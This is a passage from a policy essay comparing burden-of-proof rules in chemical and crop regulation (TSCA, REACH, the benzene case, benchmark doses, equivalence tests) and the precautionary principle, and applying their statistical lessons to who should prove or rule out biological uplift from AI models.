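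Denison (2015), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, called the first of these findings a catch-22 in *TSCA reform legislation*, because a potential risk is hard to show without the data that testing would provide. Denison thought the exposure finding was circular too. A potent carcinogen can do harm at exposures that would be trivial for a weak one, so nobody knows what counts as "substantial" until somebody has tested the chemical. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2015), a report on the bill that became the 2016 reform, repeats the criticism of the risk finding.

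In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2009) of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, told Congress that the EPA took between two and ten years to finish a rule requiring tests. The agency had issued such rules for only about 200 chemicals, or 0.3% of those on the market at the start. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but had to send only the test data they already had. In 85% of cases they had no health or safety data, so the EPA estimated the risk from molecules with a similar structure.

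Companies had little reason to find out more. A test could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. TSCA also required them to report any evidence of a substantial risk, so a company that tested voluntarily might produce evidence against itself.

### The 2016 amendment and what followed

In 2016, Congress also allowed the EPA to order tests without first finding a possible risk, whenever it needs the information to review a new chemical or evaluate the risk of an existing one. The agency must still explain why it needs the information, and it should normally start with simple screening tests. When it orders tests to help choose which chemicals to evaluate first, it may not use them to set a minimum data requirement for chemicals in general.

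Even with the new power, the EPA still has a good deal to prove. In March 2022, it ordered seven companies to test whether the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms reproduction in earthworms and quail. The companies' trade group challenged the quail test. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the EPA must support the need for a test with "substantial evidence" from the public record. The agency had relied partly on documents it disclosed only after the lawsuit began, so the court cancelled the order, more than two years after the EPA issued it.

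Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026) report in *TSCA Mid-Year Update* that, as of June 2026, the EPA had not issued a test order since October 2024. They expected no new orders until companies had submitted existing studies on five priority chemicals. Those studies are now due in 2027.

The amendment changed the default for new chemicals, so the EPA must now make a finding about each one before a company can manufacture it. In the first half of 2026, it found only 13 new chemicals and microorganisms "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. It found that all the others it finished reviewing "may" present one, which leads to an order that typically restricts how companies make or use the chemical. In Senate testimony, Engler (2026) complained that the EPA makes the "may" finding whenever it sees more than a low hazard, however much testing the company has done. If that is right, the amendment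 has weakened the incentive to test, because a company that expects restrictions regardless of its data gains little by collecting more. The same applies to an AI developer that will add safeguards regardless of its uplift study's results.

For chemicals already on sale, the EPA still carries the burden of persuasion. In September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the risk finding behind them. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA's 2020 evaluation had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the chemical's 53 uses. The court held that the agency's decision was not supported by substantial evidence, a stricter standard than courts apply to most federal agencies. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) expects the ruling to affect the whole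 TSCA programme.

When the law makes regulation the default, an agency may have to meet the same standard to justify not regulating. Congress ordered the EPA to restrict certain toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including the flame retardant decaBDE. In May 2026, another appeals court sent the decaBDE rule back to the EPA because, as Duvall and colleagues report, the agency lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to regulate some sources of exposure.

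The EPA's record with asbestos shows how long the burden can delay a restriction. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban, issued it in 1989 and lost most of it in court in 1991. By 2009, it had not completed another restriction on an existing chemical under that part of the law. In 2024, it banned several uses of the most common form of asbestos. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on 19 November, Judge Engelhardt dismissed the challenges to that ban because none of the challengers had standing to sue. The ban survives, but the court did not rule on the evidence for it.

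Companies also pay only part of the cost of the EPA's work. Their fees can cover up to 25% of the programme's annual costs or $25 million, whichever is lower, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). Congress has put off wider changes to TSCA and extended the EPA's power to collect fees only until 11 December 2026, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

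### "No data, no market" in Europe

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and draws on the precautionary principle. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). According to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), the principle of "no data, no market" has applied since 2010. The company must supply more tests for larger quantities, and the agency does not have to show a possible risk first.

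REACH puts the burden of production on companies but divides the burden of persuasion. Regulators can restrict any chemical that poses an unacceptable risk, but they must justify the restriction. For substances of very high concern, they can require companies to get permission for each use. Stephenson explains that a company must then show that it can control the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

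Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reported on 1,814 files that companies had submitted by the first deadline in 2010. It found that 58% failed at least one of the seven requirements examined, and 27% failed two or more. According to *REACH Compliance*, a report on the project by the German environment ministry (BMUV), common reasons were that the company had tested a different material from the one it registered and that the studies did not follow the official guidelines.

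The 58% figure counts a file as failing if it misses any one of seven requirements, so it is higher than the failure rate for individual entries would be. If failures were independent, a 12% failure rate for each requirement would be enough to produce it. The Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) counts individual entries in a later round of checks. On average, 45% complied, 24% did not, and the reviewers could reach no conclusion about the other 31%. A missing study means that the company had not met its burden of production, whether or not the chemical is harmful.

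The chemicals were on sale anyway, because ECHA did not examine the quality of every file before registering it. REACH originally required it to check at least 5% of files in each tonnage band, and BfR's *Mind the Gap* notes that it had the resources to check only a small percentage in depth. In 2016, ECHA opened 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report*. ECHA had picked those files partly because it expected problems, so the proportion is weak evidence about the rest. The Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reports that campaigners responded to the German findings by calling for an end to the automatic registration of files that break the rules. The EU raised the minimum share of checks to 20% in 2020.

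REACH has still produced far more data than TSCA did. The German project alone assessed more than 3,800 files on substances made or imported at 100 tonnes or more a year, whereas the EPA had required tests of about 200 existing chemicals in more than 30 years. But under REACH's rule of "no data, no market", a company could often sell a substance after submitting a file with serious gaps.

### What the benzene decision required

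In 1980, the US Supreme Court placed the burden on the regulator in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, had cut the legal limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million to 1, although the evidence of leukaemia came mostly from much higher exposures. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any level of a carcinogen to be safe, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

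The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a *significant* risk. He gave three main reasons. The law required safe workplaces, and "safe" does not mean risk-free. Under general administrative law, whoever proposes a rule carries the burden of proof. And if OSHA could regulate without showing a significant risk, it could impose enormous costs for little or no benefit.

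Stevens did not require OSHA to prove risks with scientific certainty. The agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could risk protecting workers too much rather than too little. He also roughly described what counted as a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of death plainly would not qualify, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance. This resembles a margin, although Stevens left the exact figure to the agency.

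Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the decision placed the burden of scientific uncertainty on workers. OSHA estimated the risk and readopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. The estimate gave the rule a firmer basis, but workers had weaker protection in the meantime.

A risk of one in a thousand is also hard to study directly. By the rule of three, ruling it out takes about 3,000 people without a single case, even if nothing else causes the disease. Toxicologists instead give high doses to a few dozen animals and calculate from the results how much people can safely take in. The method they use for this calculation determines whether a small study helps or hurts the company.

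### Why small animal studies made chemicals look safer

The older method is to find the "no observed adverse effect level", or NOAEL. Researchers give several groups of animals different doses and compare each group with an untreated one. The NOAEL is the highest tested dose that causes no significant increase in harm. Regulators commonly divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, with a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans.

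Each comparison is a difference test, so a study with fewer animals misses more real effects and tends to give a higher NOAEL.

Suppose a chemical harms 2% of animals at a daily dose of 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, 10% at 10 mg and 41% at 50 mg, and unexposed animals never suffer this harm. One laboratory uses 10 animals per group and another uses 50. In both laboratories, the share of animals harmed in each group is as close to the true rate as the group size allows.

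| | 10 animals per group | 50 animals per group |
|---|---|---|
| Animals harmed at 2, 10 and 50 mg | 0, 1 and 4 | 1, 5 and 20 |
| NOAEL | 10 mg | 2 mg |
| Estimated dose that harms 10% | 10.7 mg | 10.3 mg |
| Lower 95% limit for that dose | 5.5 mg | 7.5 mg |

At 10 mg, both laboratories see harm in 10% of their animals. One case in 10 against none in the untreated group could easily be chance (p = 0.5), but five in 50 against none is significant (p = 0.03, one-sided). The small study therefore gives a NOAEL five times as high, although the chemical and the observed harm rate at that dose are the same. This result is typical, because if no untreated animals are harmed, a study with 10 animals per group has only about a 1% chance of finding a significant effect at 10 mg, compared with 57% for a study with 50.

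In a 1984 paper, *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, the statistician Kenneth Crump proposed fitting a curve to all the results and estimating the dose that causes a small, specified increase in harm, instead of looking for a dose with no significant effect. Regulators then start from the lower confidence limit for that dose. Crump called this limit the "benchmark dose", but toxicologists now use the term for the estimate.

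The last two rows of the table show how this works with a simple curve, in which the share of animals harmed at dose *d* is

1 − e^(−bd)

The number *b* measures how potent the chemical is. The dose that harms 10% of animals is −ln(0.9) ÷ *b*, or about 0.105 ÷ *b*. The small study's best estimate of *b* is 0.0099, and the large study's is 0.0103, so their benchmark doses are nearly the same. But the small study is compatible with a *b* as high as 0.0192, compared with 0.0140 for the large one. Dividing 0.105 by these upper limits gives the lower limits for the dose, 5.5 mg and 7.5 mg.

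Divided by 100, the NOAEL from the small study would allow people a daily dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram, and the NOAEL from the large study only 0.02 mg. The benchmark method would allow 0.055 mg based on the small study and 0.075 mg based on the large one. Under the benchmark method, the company that ran the weaker study gets the stricter limit, and it can expect a higher one if it pays for more animals and the chemical is no more potent than it seemed.

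The benchmark method is sometimes less cautious than the NOAEL method. In the large study, the NOAEL is lower than the benchmark limit, partly because a NOAEL has to be one of the doses tested, and the next dose below 10 mg was 2 mg. About 8% of animals would still be harmed at the benchmark limit of 7.5 mg. The 10% is a chosen margin, and the division by 100 has to cover the remaining risk.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reaffirmed its preference for the benchmark method in its 2022 guidance. For effects that an animal either has or does not have, EFSA uses a 10% increase as the default. It recommends averaging results from several curves, because different curves can fit the same data but give different limits. It also moved to Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with explicit prior assumptions to give a range of probable doses. The lower end of that range can serve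 as the starting point for a safety limit, and the ratio of the upper end to the lower end measures the estimate's uncertainty.

### Two tests for genetically modified crops

EFSA uses both a difference test and a form of rule-out test for genetically modified crops. It set out the method in 2010, and an EU regulation made both tests compulsory in 2013. The company grows the modified crop at eight or more sites, with at least four plots at each. Alongside it, the company grows at least six ordinary commercial varieties and a conventional counterpart with nearly the same genes. It then measures dozens of characteristics, such as yield and the amounts of nutrients and natural toxins.

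The difference test compares the modified crop with its close counterpart and starts from the assumption that the two do not differ. The equivalence test compares the crop with ordinary varieties and starts from the assumption that it falls outside their normal range, so the company has to produce data precise enough to reject that assumption. EFSA derives the equivalence margin from the natural variation among those varieties, which people already eat.

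| Difference test | Equivalence test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Passed | No sign of a change, and any change is within the normal range |
| Significant | Passed | The crop has probably changed, but it stays within the normal range |
| Not significant | Not passed | The trial found no change but cannot exclude an important one |
| Significant | Not passed | The crop has probably changed, perhaps by more than the normal range |

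EFSA subdivides the last two rows by whether the estimate lies inside or outside the limits and whether the whole confidence interval lies outside them. If the whole interval lies outside, EFSA concludes that the crop is not equivalent for that characteristic. Assessors then examine whether the change could affect health or the environment. The company may have to provide more evidence, but the crop is not automatically banned.

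Pairing the difference test with an equivalence test protects both sides. EFSA uses a 10% error rate for the difference test, so a company that measures 50 characteristics of an unchanged crop should expect about five false alarms. The equivalence test can show that those differences are too small to matter. It also prevents a company from presenting an imprecise trial as proof that nothing has changed.

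Published AI trials fit the same table. If the margin is a doubling, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues belongs in the third row, and the study of computer-based biology tasks by Zhang and colleagues belongs in the fourth. Researchers could report both tests without recruiting more participants, but they would have to fix the margin in advance.

### What carries over to AI

A regulator that had to show a model was dangerous before demanding an uplift study would face the EPA's old catch-22. TSCA's preference for screening tests suggests a way around it. Tests that only question the model are much cheaper than human trials, and a high score could trigger the duty to run a larger study. Developers would then have some reason to get low scores, so someone would have to check that the developer had tried to bring out the model's full abilities.

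The experience of REACH suggests that a rule of "no study, no release" would not be enough by itself. The rule would also need to set a minimum study design, and somebody would have to read the studies before release. AI developers could also repeat the problem of companies testing the wrong material, by testing an early version of a model and releasing a later one.

The principle behind the benchmark method carries over best to capability testing. A regulator could base its decisions on the upper confidence limit for uplift instead of on whether the uplift was significant. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided and both arms do equally well, the upper limit for the ratio of success rates is about 3.3 with 76 people per arm and about 1.6 with 500. Requiring stronger safeguards at higher limits would give the developer of a harmless model a reason to pay for the larger trial. As with any rule-out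 test, this would not help if the participants barely used the model.

Evaluators, however, have no agreed equivalent of a dose. They could measure it in hours of access, number of attempts or the computing power a model uses to answer, but nobody knows how uplift rises with any of these. Toxicologists can manage with 50 animals because they test doses far above what people will encounter and then extrapolate downwards. Uplift studies give volunteers a few days or weeks with a model, while a determined attacker might spend years with it. Evaluators therefore have to extrapolate upwards, and they have no equivalent of the toxicologists' dividing factor of 100.

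AI testing also has no agreed margin. Toxicologists use conventions such as a 10% response, and EFSA can base its limits for crops on varieties with a long record of safe use. An AI regulator could copy the second approach by measuring how much help existing models give and allowing new models that stay within that range. But existing models have no comparable safety record, and each slightly more helpful release would widen the range for the next.

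## Does the precautionary principle settle who must prove what?

The precautionary principle, which the EU's chemicals law draws on, is roughly the idea that governments may act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. Stronger versions also make companies prove that their products are safe, so an inconclusive study counts against the company. No version specifies how much risk a company has to rule out, so a developer could accept the burden of proof and still not know how large a study to run.

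### Three versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't specify who has to show that there is a threat, or who should pay to find out.

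A group of academics and campaigners went further in the *Wingspread Statement* of January 1998. They dropped the requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that measures be cost-effective, and added that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Under this version, an AI developer with an inconclusive uplift study would not have met that burden.

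The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle position on who must prove what. EU law already treats drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission allows regulators to reverse that burden when they take a precautionary measure, but only case by case. They must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the evidence for it. Any measure should be proportionate, and it stays in force while the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high, so the company has a reason to pay for better data.

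Versions of the principle differ so much that invoking it decides little. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), the principle has no universally accepted definition, and most experts agree that it does not call for reversing the burden of proof. Majone (2002) calls it "deeply ambiguous" and warns that governments can use it to disguise protectionism. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to the principle in a recital, but that alone would not oblige a developer to rule anything out.

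### From precaution to statistical power

Fisheries scientists made the principle more precise. In *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management*, Peterman (1990) surveyed papers that had failed to reject a null hypothesis. 98% of them did not report their power or their chance of missing a real effect, yet 52% drew conclusions as if there were no effect.

Two years later, Peterman and the environmental lawyer Michael M'Gonigle responded to some marine scientists who had called the precautionary principle unscientific because it presumed harm without a statistically significant finding. They argued that a non-significant finding means little unless the study had enough power, and that scientists can calculate power as rigorously as significance.

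In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, M'Gonigle, Jamieson and colleagues (1994) suggest that anyone who wants to discharge a substance could first have to test it under a wide range of conditions, find no harmful effect in any test, and show that every test had at least 95% power to detect an effect of a specified size. They chose 95% because regulators who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm should accept no more than a 5% chance of missing real harm.

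M'Gonigle and colleagues use the pulp mills of British Columbia as an example of what can go wrong. Regulators had wrongly concluded that chlorine compounds in the mills' waste water posed no danger to marine life or human health. In 1989, the Canadian government closed several crab, prawn and shrimp fisheries because dioxin from the mills had contaminated them. The industry's association estimated that meeting one proposed discharge standard would cost C$1 billion across the province, and that a stricter standard would cost C$600 million more. Missing the danger, however, meant lost income and jobs in the fisheries, and health effects that nobody had measured. M'Gonigle and colleagues think missed harms from persistent pollutants may do more damage in the long run than false alarms, but they concede that figures for comparing the two errors are usually missing. A single case in which caution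 would have helped also can't show how often it would have been unnecessary.

The ecologist Paul Dayton argued in *Science* in 1998 for reversing the burden of proof in fisheries. A needless limit on fishing mostly costs short-term income, whereas a collapsed fish population may take decades to recover. In *Environmental effects of marine fishing* (1995), he and three co-authors had asked only for a balanced consideration of both errors.

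If a study has 95% power to detect an effect, a non-significant result also rules that effect out, at least approximately. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, a non-significant estimate is below 1.645 SE, so its upper confidence limit is below 3.29 SE, which is also the effect that the study has 95% power to detect. A company that gets a non-significant result from such a study has therefore, in practice, passed a rule-out test.

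At the usual 80% power, a non-significant result may not exclude the effect the study was designed to detect. Such a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.49 standard errors, but a non-significant estimate of 1.2 standard errors has an upper confidence limit of about 2.85. A regulator who demanded "adequate power" and accepted 80% could therefore release products whose studies had not excluded the harm in question.

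Researchers also have to choose the right effect size when they calculate power after a study. If they use the effect they observed, a result exactly at the significance threshold always has about 50% power, and every weaker result has less, so the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) criticise after-the-fact power calculations, and their list of papers on the practice includes the 1992 paper by Peterman and M'Gonigle and Dayton's article. The three-condition rule avoids this mistake because the regulator specifies the effect size. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would fail the rule because it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

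A rule-out test reaches the same goal more directly. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) recommends it for environmental regulation and traces the reasoning to Jerzy Neyman, who helped invent modern significance testing. Neyman advised researchers to decide which error was more important to avoid, then choose the null hypothesis so that the test controlled that error first. His theory never required the usual starting assumption of "no effect". *Merging precaution with sound science under the Endangered Species Act* recommends the same kind of test for rare species, because sparse data make it easy to miss a real threat and deny a species protection.

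### Why the choice of error rates is a value judgement

The philosopher Carl Cranor made a related argument about toxic chemicals. In *Scientific Conventions, Ethics and Legal Institutions* (1990), he argues that scientists who follow the usual statistical conventions tend to overlook that doing so settles moral questions. A review of his book *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993) explains that scientists have good reason to avoid false positives, because later research builds on the findings they accept. A regulator who adopts the same convention protects the scientific record but gives less protection to people exposed to the chemical.

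The regulator also cannot reduce both kinds of mistake without a larger or better study. Cranor points out in *The Normative Nature of Risk Assessment* that one cannot minimise two quantities at once. In the earlier example with 75 people per arm, cutting the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% raises the chance of missing a doubling from 69% to about 88%. If the two errors are made equally likely, each happens about 28% of the time.

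Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements about this risk. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

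Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists can't just report the evidence and let others weigh the consequences, because many of the choices happen before there is anything to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists have examined the liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, the paper industry commissioned a reading by seven pathologists, who disagreed and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

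Counting borderline growths as harmless could lead to weak regulation, while counting them as cancer could lead to unnecessary regulation. Hiding the dose groups from the pathologists would normally help, but rats in the higher-dose groups had visible liver damage, so the pathologists could recognise them. Most of the borderline growths were in these higher-dose groups.

Sample size was a problem too. With 50 rats per dose, a one-percentage-point increase in the cancer rate means half an extra case on average, which no test could detect. Yet a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

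The same choices arise in uplift studies. Graders have to decide whether a half-workable plan for an attack counts as a success, and researchers have to decide how long participants get and which tasks they attempt. Reporting a confidence interval lets readers apply their own margin, which partly meets the demand that scientists leave value judgments to others. But readers can't undo a grader's decisions about borderline plans unless the researchers publish those decisions or run the analysis both ways.

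### A rule based on the cost of each error

Hilborn and Peterman recommend combining power analysis with decision analysis, which compares the expected losses from the available choices. A simple version for choosing between restricting and releasing a model uses three quantities: the probability *p* that the model is dangerous, the benefit *B* lost by restricting a safe model, and the net loss *L* from releasing a dangerous one.

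Restriction is a mistake if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Release is a mistake if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is pL. Restriction is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)B, which means p > B ÷ (B + L)

The economist Talbot Page applied similar reasoning to environmental risks in the 1970s. As the National Academies recount, he concluded that when the possible harm is many times the benefit, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify regulation.

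The developer in the earlier example would spend $20 million on safeguards or lose $200 million by releasing a dangerous model without them. *B* is $20 million, and *L* is $180 million, which is the $200 million loss minus what the developer would have spent on safeguards if it had known the model was dangerous. It should add the safeguards if the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If the total loss, including harm to everyone else, would be $20 billion, *L* is 999 times *B* and the threshold falls to 0.1%. The developer and the public could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to restrict it.

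The rule also shows when a null result should change the decision. Suppose "dangerous" means the model doubles a 5% success rate, and "safe" means it gives no uplift. A non-significant result lowers the probability of danger, and the table gives the starting probabilities for which this drop crosses the threshold.

| | *L* is 9 times *B* | *L* is 999 times *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict if the probability of danger exceeds | 10% | 0.1% |
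| Null result with 75 people per arm justifies release if the starting probability was | 10% to 13% | 0.10% to 0.14% |
| Null result with 470 people per arm justifies release if it was | 10% to 51% | 0.1% to 0.9% |

A null result from the small study should persuade only people who were already almost ready to release the model. One from the larger study can persuade far more people, but at the higher loss ratio it still can't reassure someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance the model was dangerous.

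These thresholds are probabilities of danger, not significance levels. Adelman finds that both environmentalists and courts have confused the two. So loosening the significance level to 10% would not set the threshold at a 10% probability of danger.

The rule requires a starting probability, and two careful people may choose very different ones. It treats danger as all or nothing, so someone must choose a margin before using it. It leaves out less drastic choices, such as releasing the model to a small group first. It also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. Adelman quotes a fairness argument that does not depend on the totals: needless regulation burdens industry, while too little regulation injures people and hurts their families, so industry should bear the uncertainty.

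The rule fails in a different way when the possible loss is very large. If *L* is a million times *B*, the threshold is about one in a million. Suppose that danger has a 1% starting probability and that the study has a 1% chance of being too flawed to detect it, perhaps because participants barely used the model. The remaining risk would then be about one in 10,000 however many participants the study had, which is too high to justify release.

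### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing. Strict drug testing keeps some harmful drugs off the market but also keeps useful ones from patients. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. If governments must avoid any step that might do serious harm, they cannot regulate either. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

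In uplift testing, precaution can justify both larger and smaller studies. Concern about the model is a reason to recruit more participants, but OpenAI said it kept its study small partly because of the danger of teaching participants about biological threats. Restricting a model that is good at biology might also slow vaccine research.

The objection is strongest against a version of the principle that bans anything not proven safe. It is weaker against the Rio version, which covers only cost-effective measures, or the Commission's, which requires regulators to compare the consequences of acting and not acting. There also still has to be a default, because something has to happen to a model while the evidence is unclear. Sachs, writing about American chemical regulation, asks whether scientific uncertainty should "cut in favor of regulation, or against it". Sunstein's argument shows that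 we cannot answer this by appealing to caution without comparing the risks on each side.

Others have answered Sunstein by narrowing the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they give up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The outcomes they fear must also be realistic. Sunstein himself later defended narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms, under which governments give extra weight to the worst cases and pay something to keep their options open, while still considering the costs.

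Biological misuse fits some of these conditions well. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI-assisted epidemic, and the worst outcome would be unacceptable. Whether people care little about what they give up depends on the restriction. Classifiers that block a few dangerous topics may take almost nothing from most users, but withholding a whole model could deprive them of a great deal. The case for caution is also stronger for open-weight models, since their release is irreversible. So when evidence is weak, the narrower principle supports safeguards that take little from users more readily than a ban. It also gives less help where both choices might lead to catastrophe, for instance if the same model could speed up defence against a natural epidemic.

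### The choice of margin

A government could use the precautionary principle to assign two of the three burdens. It could follow the Wingspread version and rule against developers when the evidence is inconclusive, and follow the Commission's approach and require them to produce the evidence. The principle would not set the margin or the error rates. The Commission calls judging what risk is acceptable to society an "eminently political" responsibility, and says precautionary measures should not aim for zero risk.

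Adelman agrees that the size of the margin has no objective basis. He notes that some environmentalists may reject rule-out tests for this reason, since a margin lets an agency declare a certain amount of harm too small to matter. He answers that ordinary significance levels involve the same kind of choice but hide it behind a convention. When an agency announces a margin in advance, people can at least dispute it.

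In *Giving less power to statistical power*, Higgs and Amrhein (2025) suggest that before a study, researchers start by writing down what different ranges of results would mean in practice, then choose a sample size that gives an interval narrow enough to tell the important ranges from the unimportant ones. For an uplift study, they might state which range would allow release, which would call for safeguards and which would rule out open weights. The method makes the choice explicit, but somebody still has to decide where each range begins.

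The Wingspread participants wanted such decisions to be made openly and democratically, with the people who might be affected taking part. An engineered epidemic could affect almost everybody, so a developer that sets its own margin is deciding how much risk other people should accept.

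## Should AI developers have to rule out uplift, or should others have to show it?

Developers of the most capable models are in the best position to produce evidence about uplift, and they can reasonably be expected to rule out a stated amount of it. If a developer fails to do so for a model that runs on its own servers, adding safeguards is usually better than withholding the model. Open-weight models are a harder case because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights.

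### The case for a developer burden

In 2023, some people working on model evaluations seemed to assume that a company could release a model as long as outside evaluators found nothing wrong with it. Others objected that the developer should instead present evidence of safety for a government body to review. Their worry was reasonable, because a small study will usually miss a doubling of the success rate.

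*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, goes furthest in placing the burden on developers. It would prohibit development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer offers affirmative evidence of safety. This rule would apply before participants could be given a finished model, so an uplift study could inform the decision only by testing earlier models.

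*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk and that developers show they stay below it. Its illustrative limit for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The approach is borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

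A limit of this kind does not fix the margin for an uplift study. Suppose that it is an annual probability, that the model does not change how many people attempt an attack, and that the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the success rate in the study. If the annual chance of such an attack is *q* without the model, a model that multiplies success by *M* adds

q × (M − 1)

Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the limit allows the model to raise that rate by only a tenth, to 5.5%, and ruling out a larger rise takes about 36,000 people per arm. If *q* is 1 in a million, the limit allows the model to multiply the rate by 11, to 55%, and ruling out a larger rise takes only about 60 people per arm. Nobody knows *q* nearly this precisely, so a regulator who announced only the limit would leave the size of the study almost entirely open.

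*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that several proposals want providers to bear the risk of demonstrating compliance because they know more about their models than regulators do. Developers can also test a model before release, switch off its refusals and pay for a trial. But an uplift study measures people as well as a model, so a developer may be little better than a regulator at predicting its result. Developers' better access is a good reason to make them run or pay for the study, but a weaker reason to rule against them when a well-run study is inconclusive.

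A developer collects the revenue from a release, while most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have been its customers. A developer deciding under uncertainty therefore has little reason to count their losses. But outsiders also lose when regulators restrict a model, and a regulator would have to count those losses too. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point to scientists who need model weights for their research, and to healthcare and finance organisations that can run an open model without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

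### Does waiting for evidence mean waiting for a disaster?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from gathering the evidence they need. One of its examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. The calculation behind the rule of three shows that nine successes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 28%.

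But the launches had also produced evidence of danger. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger accident that damage on earlier flights had been a warning, even though those flights returned safely. Uplift on a harmless laboratory task is a similar warning. So the Challenger case supports looking for early signs of danger more than it supports acting without any.

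Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for evidence, but it cannot show that a particular demand is unreasonable. They criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to industry. A note added later said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers had a right to know about these ties, but the paper's argument could still be correct.

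A stronger point is that testing can create evidence against the developer. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A developer that voluntarily runs a large uplift study may create such a document. American chemical companies had a similar reason not to test.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a rule would require. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, including registration, risk assessments and incident reports.

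Under this division, a duty to run an uplift study is a process rule, while a ban on releasing models that fail a rule-out test is a substantive one. The argument in *Pitfalls* therefore supports the burden of production much more clearly than the burden of persuasion. It also doesn't address statistical power. The 15 policies that Casper and colleagues recommend include internal and independent risk assessments, but a developer could satisfy both with studies of ten people. They answer complaints about cost by noting that leading developers have already promised to assess risks. That is a good answer for paperwork, but it is less convincing for a trial with 680 people per arm, which would cost about $17 million at the laboratory trial's average cost per participant.

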